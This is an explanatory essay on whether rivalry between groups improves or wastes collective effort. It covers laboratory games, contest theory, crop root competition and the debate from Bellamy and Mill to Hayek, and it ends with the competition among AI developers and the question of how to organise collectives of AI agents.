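# Does competition between groups improve collective effort or waste it? Human institutions, AI developers and AI collectives

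## What groups compete for, and what a rival can add or cost

Groups compete when they want something that not all of them can have. Firms usually compete for customers, research teams compete for grants or credit for a discovery, and many organisations at some point compete to survive. Groups often perform better once a rival appears, but writers disagree about why. Some think the rival supplied something the group could not have produced by itself. Others think the group was badly run before, and that better rules would have brought the same improvement without the resources used in competing.

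In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, Puurtinen and Mappes (2008) put 192 students at a Finnish university into groups of four and gave each student 20 units of money per round. Students could keep the units or put some or all of them into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally among the four, regardless of who had contributed, so a student got back only half of each unit they put in. Each student ended the round with 20 units if everyone kept everything, and with 40 if everyone contributed everything.

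The students also played ten rounds with one rule added. The experimenters paired each group with another, and the poorer group paid the richer one twice the difference between their totals. Each unit a student contributed now brought that student another half unit, through a larger win or a smaller loss, which exactly offset what the student lost by giving. Over ten rounds the average student earned 251 units without a rival group and 333 with one. The average would have been 200 if nobody gave and 400 if everybody gave everything, so the groups achieved about a quarter of the possible gain without a rival and about two-thirds with one. The payments between groups cannot explain the rise, because they only moved units from one group to another.

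The rival plainly changed what people did. But the problem was the rule for dividing the pot, and an organiser could have fixed that directly, without a rival, for instance by repaying each contributor first and sharing out only the surplus. This would have required seeing who gave what, which the experimenters could do but many real managers cannot.

Choosing between these readings requires groups that have the incentive but no rival. *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation* (Jordan, Jordan and Rand, 2017) reports on such groups in a similar game with 2,828 people recruited online. Some groups played the plain game, some competed with another group for a bonus, and some had no rival but received the same bonus if they passed a randomly chosen benchmark. In the second of the four studies, people gave 54% of their money in the plain game, 72% when competing and 71% when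 facing the benchmark. Across all four studies, competition had no detectable advantage over the benchmark, and the sample was large enough that a gap of six percentage points would probably have shown up. However, people in competing groups cared less than the others whether a member of another group won or lost money.

This looks like a clear result in favour of better rules, with two reservations. Each person made a single decision over 30 cents, which is weak evidence about years of work in an organisation. The researchers also told players to expect a benchmark of around 200 units out of a possible 300, close to what groups in their first study had given. A manager with no other group to look at would have had to guess that figure.

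### Rivals, colleagues and parallel teams

The word "competition" covers several arrangements, and people often use evidence about one of them to argue about another.

When groups compete, as two airlines on the same route do, the members of each group win or lose together. Competitive pressure is the effect on a group of knowing that a rival may take its customers, prize or funding, or threaten its survival. This pressure gives members a reason to help each other. Puurtinen and Mappes asked their students how they had seen the other members of their group. The students saw them more as collaborators when there was a rival group and more as competitors when there wasn't.

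Competition within a group, by contrast, can discourage members from helping each other. If a shop pays a monthly bonus to its best seller, a seller who teaches a colleague a good technique may lose the bonus to that colleague. Dutcher (2024), in *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams*, studied teams whose members differ in ability and found that a larger bonus did not increase effort enough to make up for the lost help. So competition within an office is poor evidence about the effects of competition between offices, and vice versa.

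Parallel work does not require competition. One authority can pay several teams to try different approaches to the same problem, and no team loses anything if another succeeds first. The best-known case is the American atomic bomb project. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recounts that the authorities at first supported five methods of producing the material for a bomb, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million, and carried four into production. They had good reason to hedge because the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

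The economist Richard Nelson showed with an imaginary fighter aircraft that such hedging can even save money. In his example, which Scherer sets out, a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40% chance that the design is good, in which case finishing it costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it costs another $100 million and takes another 50 months. An air force that builds one prototype can expect to spend $90 million over 58 months. If it has two teams build one each at the same time and then discards one prototype, the chance that at least one is good rises to 64%, the expected cost falls to $88 million and the expected time falls to about 51 months.

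Scherer objects that Nelson left out a cheaper plan, in which the air force builds one prototype, tests it, and starts another only if the first disappoints. With up to three successive attempts, the expected cost drops to about $80 million, but the expected time grows to nearly 66 months. By this estimate, parallel teams mostly save time. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, had himself limited the case for them to projects that seek a large advance, where nobody knows which design is best and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

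Scherer notes that the American military sometimes ran its parallel projects as head-to-head competitions, and had two full-scale prototypes built for comparison before choosing each of the designs that became the F-22 and F-35 fighters. A company that loses such a comparison loses a great deal. If the programme succeeds, the reason may be that there was a second design or that the companies feared losing, and we can't tell which from the finished aircraft.

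### Why a group may do less than it could

A rival can only improve a group that has room to improve. Two old problems explain why most groups have some.

Free riding means contributing little to a shared result while enjoying a full share of it. The student who keeps all 20 units and collects a quarter of the pot is a free rider. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the clearest early statement of the problem to David Hume. He observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, because each can see that the work stops if he stays at home. A thousand neighbours will hardly manage it, because each can reason that the others will drain the meadow without him or that his work would not have made the difference.

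The principal–agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone to act for you when their aims differ from yours and you cannot see all they do. A car owner who pays a garage by the hour faces this problem, as do a company's shareholders. Both conditions matter. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' plain account of the work of Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, points out that full insurance would cause no trouble if everyone were equally careful with or without it, or if insurers could see every careless act.

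The usual remedy is to pay for results, but results depend on luck as well as effort and cover only part of the job. A school that pays teachers by test scores, for example, may get less teaching of whatever the tests leave out. Holmström showed in 1982 that members of a team that divides all its income among themselves will generally work too little. An outside owner can help, even without a rival team, because the members' pay then no longer has to add up to the team's income.

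When neither pressure nor good rules get an organisation to do its best, it produces less than it could, even though nobody has made an identifiable mistake. The economist Harvey Leibenstein used the term X-inefficiency for output lost because an organisation lacks that pressure.

### What a rival can supply

Suppose that a town has one bakery and a second one opens across the street.

The first baker can now judge whether two hundred loaves a day is a good result by comparing it with the rival's. Contract theorists recommend something similar for managers. They would tie managers' pay to how their firm's shares do against those of similar firms, so that a boom that lifts every firm isn't mistaken for skill. Judging a group against similar groups, and not by its own result alone, is called relative performance evaluation. Comparison can also motivate people when their pay doesn't depend on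 it. In *The Inter-Group Comparison* (Böhm and Rockenbach, 2013), German students played a common-pot game for 20 rounds, and some of them could see what another group was giving on average. These students gave about 40% more, even though no money depended on the other group, and they reacted more strongly to falling behind than to being ahead.

The baker also gains a reason to try, since customers who dislike yesterday's bread can now cross the street.

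If one of a town's two bakeries is much worse than the other, it will eventually close, and the average loaf in town will improve even if neither baker has learned anything. Economists and biologists call this selection, meaning improvement that comes from better groups surviving or growing while worse ones shrink or close.

Finally, the newcomer may try something the first baker had never considered or had wrongly dismissed, such as opening at five in the morning.

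A town council that owned both bakeries could arrange some of this by publishing sales figures, closing the worse shop and telling one manager to experiment. Much of the argument about rivalry is over whether such an owner would do these things well enough, and for how long.

### What rivalry can cost

Some of the effort cancels out. The two bakers may print leaflets every week to win the same customers back from each other, and the town eats no more bread. In a contest, several parties spend effort to win a prize, and the losers do not get their effort back. The biologist Richard Dawkins sees forests this way, because trees grow tall trunks only because other trees do and would catch the same sunlight if all of them stayed low. *What Competition in Nature Should Teach Us about Markets*, an opinion piece on a Scientific American blog, applies the same idea to drug companies, which by one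 estimate from 2008 spent 24% of their revenue on marketing and 13% on research. Some of that marketing presumably tells doctors things they did not know, so not all of it need be waste.

Competition can also waste money when a newcomer pays to set up a business and then draws most of its customers from existing suppliers. Business stealing is the part of a competitor's gain that is only a transfer from its rivals. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency*, showed that when a new firm causes existing firms to produce less, entry is worth more to the newcomer than to society, so too many firms may pay the set-up costs. In radio, for example, a new station takes many of its listeners from the old ones. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, a study of 135 American metropolitan areas, notes that an extra station may offset the loss by bringing prices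 down or giving listeners more choice.

Duplication means that two or more groups each do work that would have served them all if done once. A second oven is duplication if it bakes bread that the first had the spare capacity to bake. Duplication is harder to identify in research, because a second attempt at the same problem raises the chance that someone solves it. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* includes this benefit in its model and still finds that competing firms may duplicate too much.

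Groups that race to be first have to hurry. The second baker may open before anyone has tested the ovens. Scherer lists three ways to speed up a development project: add more people, each of whom contributes less than the last; start the next step before tests of the previous one are complete; or try several approaches at once. All three cost money, and starting before the tests are complete also means acting on less information. A single authority in a hurry faces the same drawbacks, as the bomb project did.

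The last cost falls on people who are in neither group. When two bus companies pay their drivers by the passenger, the drivers race each other to the stops and put pedestrians at risk. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on others and that the decider ignores. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, gives pollution as the standard harmful example. A factory owner who considers the price of fuel but not the neighbours' medical bills produces too much. Externalities can also be benefits. Others can use the knowledge from a firm's research without paying, so the firm has too little reason to do the research. Competing firms may therefore do too little research, but they may also do too much because they repeat each other's work. Only measurement can settle which effect is larger in a given industry.

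### Why the question comes up for AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In late 2026 the leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices twice a year, also covers Meta, xAI, the French firm Mistral and the Chinese firms Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The institute publishes its grades because it thinks competitive pressure may reward profits over safety. Axios reported the institute's finding that the largest companies had weakened key commitments (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The worry is about racing, which means advancing AI capability as fast as possible because a rival may get there first. The technology commentator Siegler thought in August that the race had briefly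 slackened, though no formal agreement required it (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026). The opposite policy is pacing, which means deliberately advancing capability more slowly so that safety work can keep up. A developer might do this alone or under a common rule that binds every developer at once. Critics reply that a slowdown could entrench the companies already in front, as Allyn reported in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026).

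The question also comes up inside the companies' products. AI agents are programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps. The investor Benaich (2026) reports in *The State of AI Report 2026* that they now do valuable work in software and science. Developers increasingly run agents in large groups, so someone must decide how to organise an AI collective, meaning many agents that work on a shared task. One option is top-down control, where one authority sets the goals, divides the work and judges the results for the whole collective. Another is to let agents bid and trade, or to set teams against each other.

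In *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, the research group AI Impacts considers how far human institutions can serve as a guide to AI. Most of the small studies it surveyed found that groups outperform individuals. In one from 1932, on problems that nobody solved, the person who rejected a wrong suggestion was usually not the one who had made it. Those groups corrected their errors without a rival group present. AI Impacts also warns that the analogy is limited. Nobody can easily separate a human being into cognitive modules and recombine them, so there are fewer ways to build an organisation out of people than out of software.

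## The case that needing rivals is a fault of design

The Finnish students who gave more to the common pot once they had a rival group were the same people, with the same money, as before. The rival brought them no skill or equipment that they had lacked. Cases like this suggest a general argument against relying on competition:

1. The best a group can do depends on its members, its tools and its organisation.
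2. A rival changes none of these.
3. So if a group does better when a rival appears, it was doing less than it could before, and its own incentives were the reason.
4. A better design would remove the fault, and would also save the energy that the group now spends on winning.

Writers have defended parts of this argument since the nineteenth century, though few would accept all of it. They disagree about whether the fault lies inside the group, where a manager might correct it, or in the relations between groups, where no group can correct it alone.

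### One factory, one nation, one world

The American writer Edward Bellamy made the argument in a novel, *Looking Backward From 2000 to 1887*. It was published in January 1888 and sold more than half a million copies, and his admirers started a political movement to put his ideas into practice. The hero falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000 to find that the nation runs all industry. He cannot understand how everyone lives so well, because in his own day an equal share of the national product would have come to only three or four hundred dollars a year.

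His host, Dr Leete, calls competition "another word for dissipation of energy" and blames the poverty of the nineteenth century mainly on four kinds of waste. Investors could not see what other investors were planning, so four or five businesses failed for each one that succeeded. Rivals put their effort into ruining each other. Crises wrecked industry every five to ten years. And some capital and labour always stood idle because investing was risky. Leete adds that buying, selling and delivering goods once occupied an eighth of the population, whereas the new system needs only one worker in eighty.

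These figures come from a novelist, but Leete's main argument doesn't depend on them, because he thinks most of the gain comes from working under a single control. He points to the great textile mills, which combined a hundred processes under one roof, and says the same workers would have made far less cloth separately, however friendly they were. He expects a whole nation under one management to gain in the same proportion.

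The inference from the mill to the nation is doubtful because a mill owner in 1887 had to compete with other mills to sell cloth, and a visitor admiring the survivors would not have seen the mills that had gone bankrupt. Leete also uses the German army under Moltke as a model of efficiency, which is an odd choice for an opponent of rivalry, since generals organise armies to beat other armies.

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician whose teaching on quality influenced Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War, made a narrower case against competition inside a firm. In *Out of the Crisis* he told managers to abolish annual merit ratings and break down the barriers between departments. He thought most differences in results came from the system managers had set up, and that ranking people therefore rewarded and punished them largely for things they did not control. Alfie Kohn's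 *No Contest* (1986) is a broader attack, arguing that trying to do well and trying to beat others are different aims, and that people often do worse work when they are focused on beating someone. But both men were concerned mainly with competition between individuals in a school or workplace, so we can learn little from them about rivalry between whole firms.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander finds the fault in how competitors interact. In his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), he imagines rats that arrive on an island with plenty of food and have time to make art. They breed until the island can feed no more of them. After that, rats that give up art to look for food leave more young, and after some generations no rat makes art. Alexander thinks any sufficiently intense competition works like this. Competitors who sacrifice some other value for an advantage do well at first, but once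 everyone has made the same sacrifice, they have all lost that value and no one has the advantage.

Good management inside one family of rats would not help. Alexander's remedy is a "garden", in which a single gardener decides what grows where. A government acts as a gardener when it forbids factories to pollute a lake. But politicians compete for office and countries compete with each other, so he ultimately hopes for a superintelligent AI that shares human values to act as gardener over everything. He still credits competition for customers and voters with much of the success of capitalist democracies, and he admits that putting one person in charge risks creating a dictator like Stalin.

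In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) described such an arrangement more carefully. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control such things as taxes and territory. It might be a world democracy, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. Any of these could end arms races and stop a race to colonise space from using up the resources the colonists were racing for.

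Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not arise eventually, but he does not assume it will be good. At present, if one state ruins its economy, other states overtake it, some of its people leave, and foreign inventions and examples reach the people who stay. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to exert these pressures, and with enough surveillance it might last for ever. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within itself as a precaution. This is a large concession, because it means that even a well-designed singleton might need some of what rivals provide.

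### The arithmetic of a contest

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a model for calculating how much rivals spend on trying to win. Several equal rivals want a prize worth V. Each decides how much to spend, and its chance of winning is its share of the total. Nobody gets the money back.

A rival who spends x on a prize worth V, while the others together spend Y, can expect a net gain of Vx/(x + Y) − x. That gain is largest when one more unit of spending adds exactly one unit of expected prize, which happens when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. If all n rivals reason the same way, Y is (n − 1)x. Each then spends (n − 1)V/n², and together they spend (n − 1)V/n.

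In Tullock's model, two rivals for a prize of 100 spend 25 each, or 50 in all. Five rivals for the same prize spend 16 each, or 80 in all, and each rival's expected gain falls from 25 to 4. *Rent-seeking and Tullock's model*, a companion to a lecture course, works through the case of three players and a prize of €120. They spend €80 between them, which leaves a combined gain of €40.

The rivals could do much better by agreeing to spend little. If two of them spent 1 each, their chances would still be even and each could expect to gain 49. But either could then raise its spending to 9, win nine times out of ten and expect to gain 81. Such an agreement therefore needs someone to enforce it.

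Tullock had first written about such spending in 1967, with monopolies and regulation in mind. A firm that lobbies for an exclusive licence uses up real work to move money from other people to itself. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison recall in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking* that early versions of the theory implied rivals would spend a dollar for every dollar they hoped to capture. The 1980 formula approaches this result as the number of rivals grows, with ten rivals spending a combined 90 on a prize of 100.

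The model assumes that the rivals are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average winnings, and that their effort has no use except to win. Most of the result depends on the effort being useless. If a government gave out the exclusive licence by drawing lots, every firm would have the same chance as before and nobody would spend anything on lobbying. If a town chose an architect for its new library by drawing lots, it would also save the architects a lot of work, but it would lose the competing designs that were the reason for holding a competition. Even in a version of the model where effort is useful because it enlarges the prize, rivals still spend more than is efficient.

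So the formula gives the waste in a contest only after someone has worked out how much of the effort had no use except to win, which is hard for something like advertising.

### Trees, soybeans and wheat

The energy is easier to measure in plants, because biologists can dry and weigh a plant's roots, stems and seeds. Dawkins, quoted in the Scientific American piece, calls tree trunks "standing monuments to futile competition". He imagines a Forest of Friendship in which all the trees agree to stay low, but any tree that broke the agreement would shade the rest.

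Gersani, Brown and colleagues (2001), in *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition*, looked for a similar race between roots. They grew some soybean plants alone, each with its own soil, and others in pairs that shared twice as much soil and nutrients, so the amount available per plant was the same. The sharing plants grew 85% more root, but the plants with their own soil produced 30% more seed by weight, with more pods, more seeds per pod and slightly heavier seeds. Total plant weight did not differ, so the sharing plants seem to have diverted material from seeds to roots.

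One would expect this if a plant keeps growing roots for as long as it gains at least as much from each new root as it uses to grow it. In shared soil, some of the food a new root collects would otherwise have gone to the neighbour, so this is a case of business stealing. In *Root tragedy of the commons*, Cabal (2022) reconstructed the underlying model and found that the waste grows with the number of rivals, as it does in Tullock's contest. Each plant grows about 15% more root when two share the soil than when each has its own, and about 30% more when ten share it.

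A weakness of this experiment is that each sharing plant could spread through twice as much soil, and plants may grow more roots when they have more room. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *No neighbour-induced increase in root growth of soybean and sunflower*, gave every plant the same space by dividing each pot in two. In half the pots the divider was a fine mesh that let through water and nutrients but not roots, and in the other half it was a solid plastic film. The soybeans grew equally well in both, and the sunflowers grew slightly less root with the mesh than with the film.

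Cabal replies that the mesh removed the competition for food that the experiment was meant to test. Two similar plants drain their halves of the pot at about the same rate, so little food crosses from one side to the other, and neither plant can gain by taking it. If so, the newer result shows that soybeans do not react to the mere presence of a neighbour, but not whether they race for food that they really share. Chen and colleagues accept that incomplete sharing could explain their result. They also list species, such as oats, in which other researchers found no race. The soybean figures are a good example of how rivalry can waste energy, but not a reliable estimate of how much it usually wastes.

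Wheat is a better test of the argument, because people redesigned it. *Donald's Ideotype and Growth Redundancy* describes the problem breeders faced. Strong competitors take light and nutrients from their neighbours, produce more seed and spread until their only neighbours are each other. They then lose their advantage but still grow large stems and roots, so each plant yields less seed than the weaker plants it replaced. The agronomist C. M. Donald concluded in the 1960s that the ideal crop plant should be a weak competitor.

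During the 1960s and 1970s breeders brought in genes that shorten the stem. Each of the two main genes reduces wheat's height by 15–20%, and together they reduce it by 40%, according to *The 160 bp Insertion in the Promoter of Rht-B1i*. *The Impact of the Wheat Rht-B1b Semi-Dwarfing Allele on Photosynthesis* reports that by the late 1990s more than 70% of the world's wheat varieties carried one of the original dwarfing genes. The plants put less into straw and more into grain. Shortening wheat also had a benefit besides ending the height race. Tall wheat tends to fall over when farmers fertilise it heavily, and short wheat does not, according to *Developmental Pathways Are Blueprints for Designing Successful Crops*.

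A cooperative plant yields poorly among strong competitors. *Biomass Allocation Responses to Root Interactions in Wheat Cultivars* (Zhu, Weiner and colleagues, 2022) compared a traditional Chinese wheat with a variety released in 1997. The two are about equally tall but differ in how strongly they compete in other ways. The modern variety produced more grain when each was grown in a separate plot. The researchers also sowed the two in equal numbers in the same plot. If mixing them had made no difference, each would have produced 50% of its separate-plot yield, but the traditional wheat produced 73% and the modern one 30%. A field of weak competitors stays productive only if someone keeps strong competitors out, as farmers do by choosing their seed and pulling up weeds.

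Cooperation needs no policing when the members of a group are genetically identical. *Kin selection theory and the design of cooperative crops* (Biernaskie, 2022) sets out a simple model in which a plant gains by being more competitive than its group, while the group's total output falls as its average competitiveness rises. On a scale from 0 to 1, natural selection settles at a competitiveness of 1 − R, where R measures how genetically alike the group's members are. Unrelated plants compete as hard as they can. If R is one half, they compete half as hard and the group produces half of its maximum. Identical plants do not compete at all, because neighbours share the same strategy, so one that harms neighbours also harms the plants that use it.

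The history of wheat also shows how a designer can go wrong. Each field had a single owner for thousands of years before anyone bred Donald's kind of plant. *Symmetric response to competition in binary mixtures of cultivars* suggests that the delay came from how farmers measured yield. For most of history they counted the seeds harvested for each seed sown, which was between four and seven in Europe in the 1770s. This measure favoured tall, spreading plants that took space from their neighbours. Selection began to favour less competitive plants only after other uses put pressure on land and farmers turned to yield per area. The old measure may have made sense while land was plentiful, but it meant that owners with full control of their fields were encouraging competition within them.

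Biernaskie thinks that even the breeders who ended the race probably did not set out to make plants cooperate. They wanted more grain, and one way to get it was to compare whole plots and keep the best. This competition between plots helped to remove competition among the plants in each plot.

### Whether anyone can build the better design

The claim that a rival changes nothing about a group holds better in laboratory experiments than in markets, where a rival can reveal useful information. When a second baker starts selling bread at five in the morning, the first learns that people will buy it at that hour, and this knowledge is a new resource, just as an oven would be. The argument also leaves out selection, which can raise the average by removing weaker groups, even if every group always does its best.

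If a group really was holding back, its members could have done better with the same tools, but knowing this doesn't show how to get them to do so without a rival. Jordan and colleagues found a benchmark that worked as well as a rival, but this was for a single decision in a game. It is harder for a ministry to keep its only railway improving for thirty years. Inspectors and reports also take effort, and nobody can say in advance that they will take less than a competitor's advertising would have. Bostrom has the same reservation about the singleton, whose extra layers of bureaucracy might use more resources than coordination saves.

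John Stuart Mill had already answered an earlier version of the argument, made by the socialists of his time. In the *Principles of Political Economy* (Book IV, chapter 7) he agreed with much of it. He hoped workers' cooperatives would gradually replace most private firms. He also thought, as Bellamy did later, that the country had far too many shopkeepers and dealers, since adding more of them only divides the same work among more people. But he rejected the attack on competition itself, and thought the socialists had overlooked how lazy people are about change. Once people have reached a tolerable way of life, he argued, they tend to stay in it and let their abilities rust.

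Mill thinks the general assembly of a cooperative would hardly agree to adopt a promising new machine unless its members knew that rival cooperatives might adopt it and leave them behind. Using the machine would mean trouble and new habits for every member. He grants that competition may not be the best stimulus imaginable, but he considers it necessary for the present and says nobody can foresee when progress will be possible without it.

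Mill can accept that the cooperative is doing less than it could and that its own incentives are to blame. But he denies that this makes a better design achievable, because the people who would have to adopt it are comfortable without it. An assembly willing to vote for a rule forcing it to try new machines would hardly need the rule. An outsider could impose one, but Friedrich Hayek doubted that an outsider would know enough, and the economist Robin Hanson doubts that an outsider without rivals would stay alert.

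Mill's position has a gap too. Persky points out in *Mill's Incomplete Political Economy of Socialist Competition* that Mill never explained what would happen to cooperatives that fell behind. If they close, their members lose their work, and some of the waste Bellamy wanted to abolish returns. If the public rescues them, the assembly can safely vote against the new machine.

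## The case that rivals supply what no controller can

Mill's cooperative refused to buy a machine it already knew about. Often, though, nobody knows yet which machine is worth buying, and the economist Friedrich Hayek based his defence of competition on that ignorance. Other writers argue that rivals make managers work harder, help owners tell skill from luck, or expose the mistakes of whoever is in charge. These arguments need separate treatment because a reply that succeeds against one often doesn't apply to the others.

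### Finding out what to do

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, pointed out that both sides of the dispute over economic planning wanted planning, but disagreed about whether one authority or many separate people should do it. He thought the answer depended on who had the necessary knowledge. A panel of experts may well have the best scientific knowledge, but a lot of useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place. One person knows that a ship is about to sail half empty, and another knows that a machine is standing idle. A central authority cannot get such facts from statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location and quality.

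People with local knowledge still need to know something about everyone else's needs, and Hayek thought they could learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price goes up. Tens of thousands of users then economise, and hardly any of them need to know why it rose.

In a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek went further and argued that competition uncovers facts nobody knew before. If we already knew the best products and the cheapest ways to make them, competition between firms would be as wasteful as a race whose winner we knew in advance. Hayek therefore agrees with Bellamy that competition would be wasteful if a planner knew everything. In the real world, the baker who opens at five in the morning finds out whether anyone wants bread at that hour. If people do, the other bakers have to open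 early too or lose customers. This is also an answer to Mill's worry about comfortable assemblies, since a few people willing to experiment can change everyone's habits without first winning a vote.

Hayek admits that the cost of discovering things this way is "considerable", but he thinks we should compare it with the cost of other methods we could use, not with an ideal that nobody knows how to reach. He also says that nobody can measure the benefit in the cases that matter, because we don't know what there was to discover. We can only check whether societies that rely on competition discover more than others, and he thinks the history of civilisation shows that they do. This is weak support, because such societies differ in many other ways. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) adds that innovations have consequences nobody can predict, so a fast pace of discovery does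 not prove that competition serves the common good.

In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a socialist country could have useful prices without private owners. A planning board would set a price for each good, raise it if demand exceeded supply, and lower it if supply exceeded demand. Consumers would shop freely. According to the summary in the Mises Institute's *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, managers of state enterprises would plan just as private entrepreneurs do. Hayek objected that nobody could solve the thousands of equations involved. Thirty years after his proposal, Lange replied that a computer could solve them in less than a second. He called the market a computing device of the pre-electronic age, and a poor one, because its slow adjustments cause booms and slumps. He granted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer.

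Faster computers answer the objection about equations, but they do not supply the facts that go into them. Lange's board can find the price at which people will buy all the available tin, but it cannot use the same method to find out whether they would like something that nobody has made yet. Lange noticed this difficulty himself, writing that the creation of a television industry created the demand for television sets, not the other way round. He concluded that current prices could not guide long-term investment and that planners should decide it.

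Yet planners, like firms, cannot look up the demand for a product that does not exist. They could pay several teams to try different ideas, as the American authorities did when they backed five ways of making material for an atomic bomb. But planners are much less likely to pay for an idea that they all consider foolish, whereas in a market its inventor needs to persuade only one investor out of many.

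Herbert Simon, a former student of Lange's, questioned how much of the activity in a market economy takes place through markets. In *Organizations and Markets* (1991), he imagined a visitor from Mars with a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor sees mostly green in both the United States and the Soviet Union, because most people are employees who work inside an organisation, and might wonder why anyone calls this a market economy. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), Simon estimated that roughly 80% of American economic activity takes place inside organisations. Conversable Economist's *Some Ruminations from Mars on Organizations and Informal Jobs* (2020) adds that about 90% of workers in low-income countries have informal jobs, typically working for themselves or their families, so large organisations are particularly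 characteristic of rich economies.

Simon agreed with Hayek that decisions should go to people with local knowledge, but he thought a good organisation could arrange that too. A head office can leave most decisions to its divisions and keep a few for itself, such as who runs each division and how much it may invest. It can also do things that a market does badly, such as getting the department that makes widgets and the department that sells them to work from the same forecast, even if the forecast is uncertain. Many employees also feel loyal to their organisation and do more for it than any supervisor could enforce.

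Simon's point refutes the idea that only markets can use scattered knowledge. It is a weaker objection to the case for rivals, because most of the large firms he had in mind have competitors, and Soviet enterprises mostly did not. The two countries looked alike through the Martian's telescope but performed very differently. Simon concluded from the collapse of the Eastern European economies around 1990 that a modern economy needs markets, and from their poor performance afterwards that it also needs effective organisations. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig have since asked whether AI will shift the boundary between markets and organisations by giving head offices much more of the local knowledge.

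### Getting managers to try

Hayek disliked the usual talk of incentives because he thought prices mattered mainly for showing people what to do and only secondarily for making them work hard. Harvey Leibenstein's argument, by contrast, is about how hard people work.

Economists had usually measured a monopoly's harm by the sales its high price prevents. Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, showed that this harm tends to be small. Suppose that monopolies produce half of a country's output, charge 20% more than competing firms would, and lose 30% of their sales as a result. The standard estimate of the loss is half the price gap times the lost sales, halved again because monopolies produce only half of the output. This gives ½ × 0.2 × 0.3 × ½, or 1.5% of national output. Leibenstein thought these assumptions were far too pessimistic. One study had put the actual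 loss in the United States in 1929 at 0.07%.

The calculation assumes that a monopoly still produces everything as cheaply as it can, and Leibenstein doubted this. If a third of all industries were monopolies and the lack of pressure raised their costs by just 0.3%, the waste would come to 0.1% of output, more than the 1929 estimate. The cases he collected suggested far larger figures. At two Egyptian oil refineries less than half a mile apart, workers in one produced nearly twice as much as workers in the other for many years. When the worse refinery got new managers, it began to improve quickly with the same workforce. Advisers from the International Labour Organization visited firms in several countries and often cut costs by more than 25% without new capital, through changes to things like factory layout or waste handling. In a later note, *This Week's Citation Classic*, Leibenstein traced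 the slack partly to employment contracts, which never specify everything and so leave people some choice about how hard they work.

Leibenstein warned that his cases might not be typical. They show that many organisations could do much better, but new managers or visiting advisers made the improvements, not competitors, so a defender of better design could use the same evidence. But some of the firms in Pakistan had gone back to their old methods by the time the advisers returned, as one would expect if the advice had brought knowledge but no lasting pressure.

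The article drew heavy criticism, led by the Chicago economist George Stigler (Perelman 2011, *Retrospectives*). Stigler argued that workers who take things easy are producing leisure, which they value, so lower output need not be waste. This is fair if the workers' comfort is worth more than the lost output, but less convincing if customers pay for that comfort and can't buy elsewhere.

Hart (1983), in *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme*, gave one explanation of how competition could reduce slack. Suppose a hired manager runs a chain of bakeries, and the owners can see the profit but not the manager's effort. A loaf sells for £2 and costs £1.80 to make if the manager is careful, so the owners expect a profit of 20p. Then cheaper flour saves 20p a loaf. If only this chain gets the cheap flour, the manager can let other costs rise by 20p and still report the usual profit. If every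 bakery gets it, those that maximise profit bake more bread, and the price falls to perhaps £1.85. The manager can then waste only 5p a loaf before the owners notice.

Hart assumed that managers want a certain income and gain nothing from having more. Scharfstein (1988), in *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack*, assumed instead that extra pay could motivate them, and found that competition may then make managerial slack worse. He concluded that economists did not yet understand exactly how competition affects incentives. A rival can also weaken incentives simply by taking customers. A baker who sells 400 loaves a day gains £4 a day by cutting the cost of a loaf by a penny. If a new bakery takes half the customers, the same improvement takes as much effort but is worth only £2 a day.

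We can't tell from theory alone whether a rival will make managers try harder. Fear that their firm will close pushes them to try harder, but smaller rewards push them to try less, and the balance may differ from one industry to the next.

### Telling effort from luck

Rivals also help an owner who can't tell whether a bad year was the manager's fault. Relative performance evaluation, which judges the manager's results against those of similar groups, can remove the effect of luck they all share. Bengt Holmström worked out in 1982 when this helps.

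Suppose that each bakery's sales depend on its effort, on luck that affects the whole town, such as the weather, and on private luck, such as a broken oven. The size of the swings that luck causes is measured by their standard deviation. The square of the standard deviation is the variance, and the variances of independent sources of luck add up. Let the shared luck have a standard deviation of 10 loaves and each bakery's private luck a standard deviation of 3.

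If the owner looks at one bakery's sales alone, the weather and the bakery's private luck both obscure its effort, and the variance is 10² + 3² = 109. If the owner subtracts the other bakery's sales, the weather cancels out but the other bakery's private luck is added, so the variance is 3² + 3² = 18. Extra effort worth five loaves is easy to miss in the first case, where it is less than half a standard deviation, but it is more than one standard deviation in the second.

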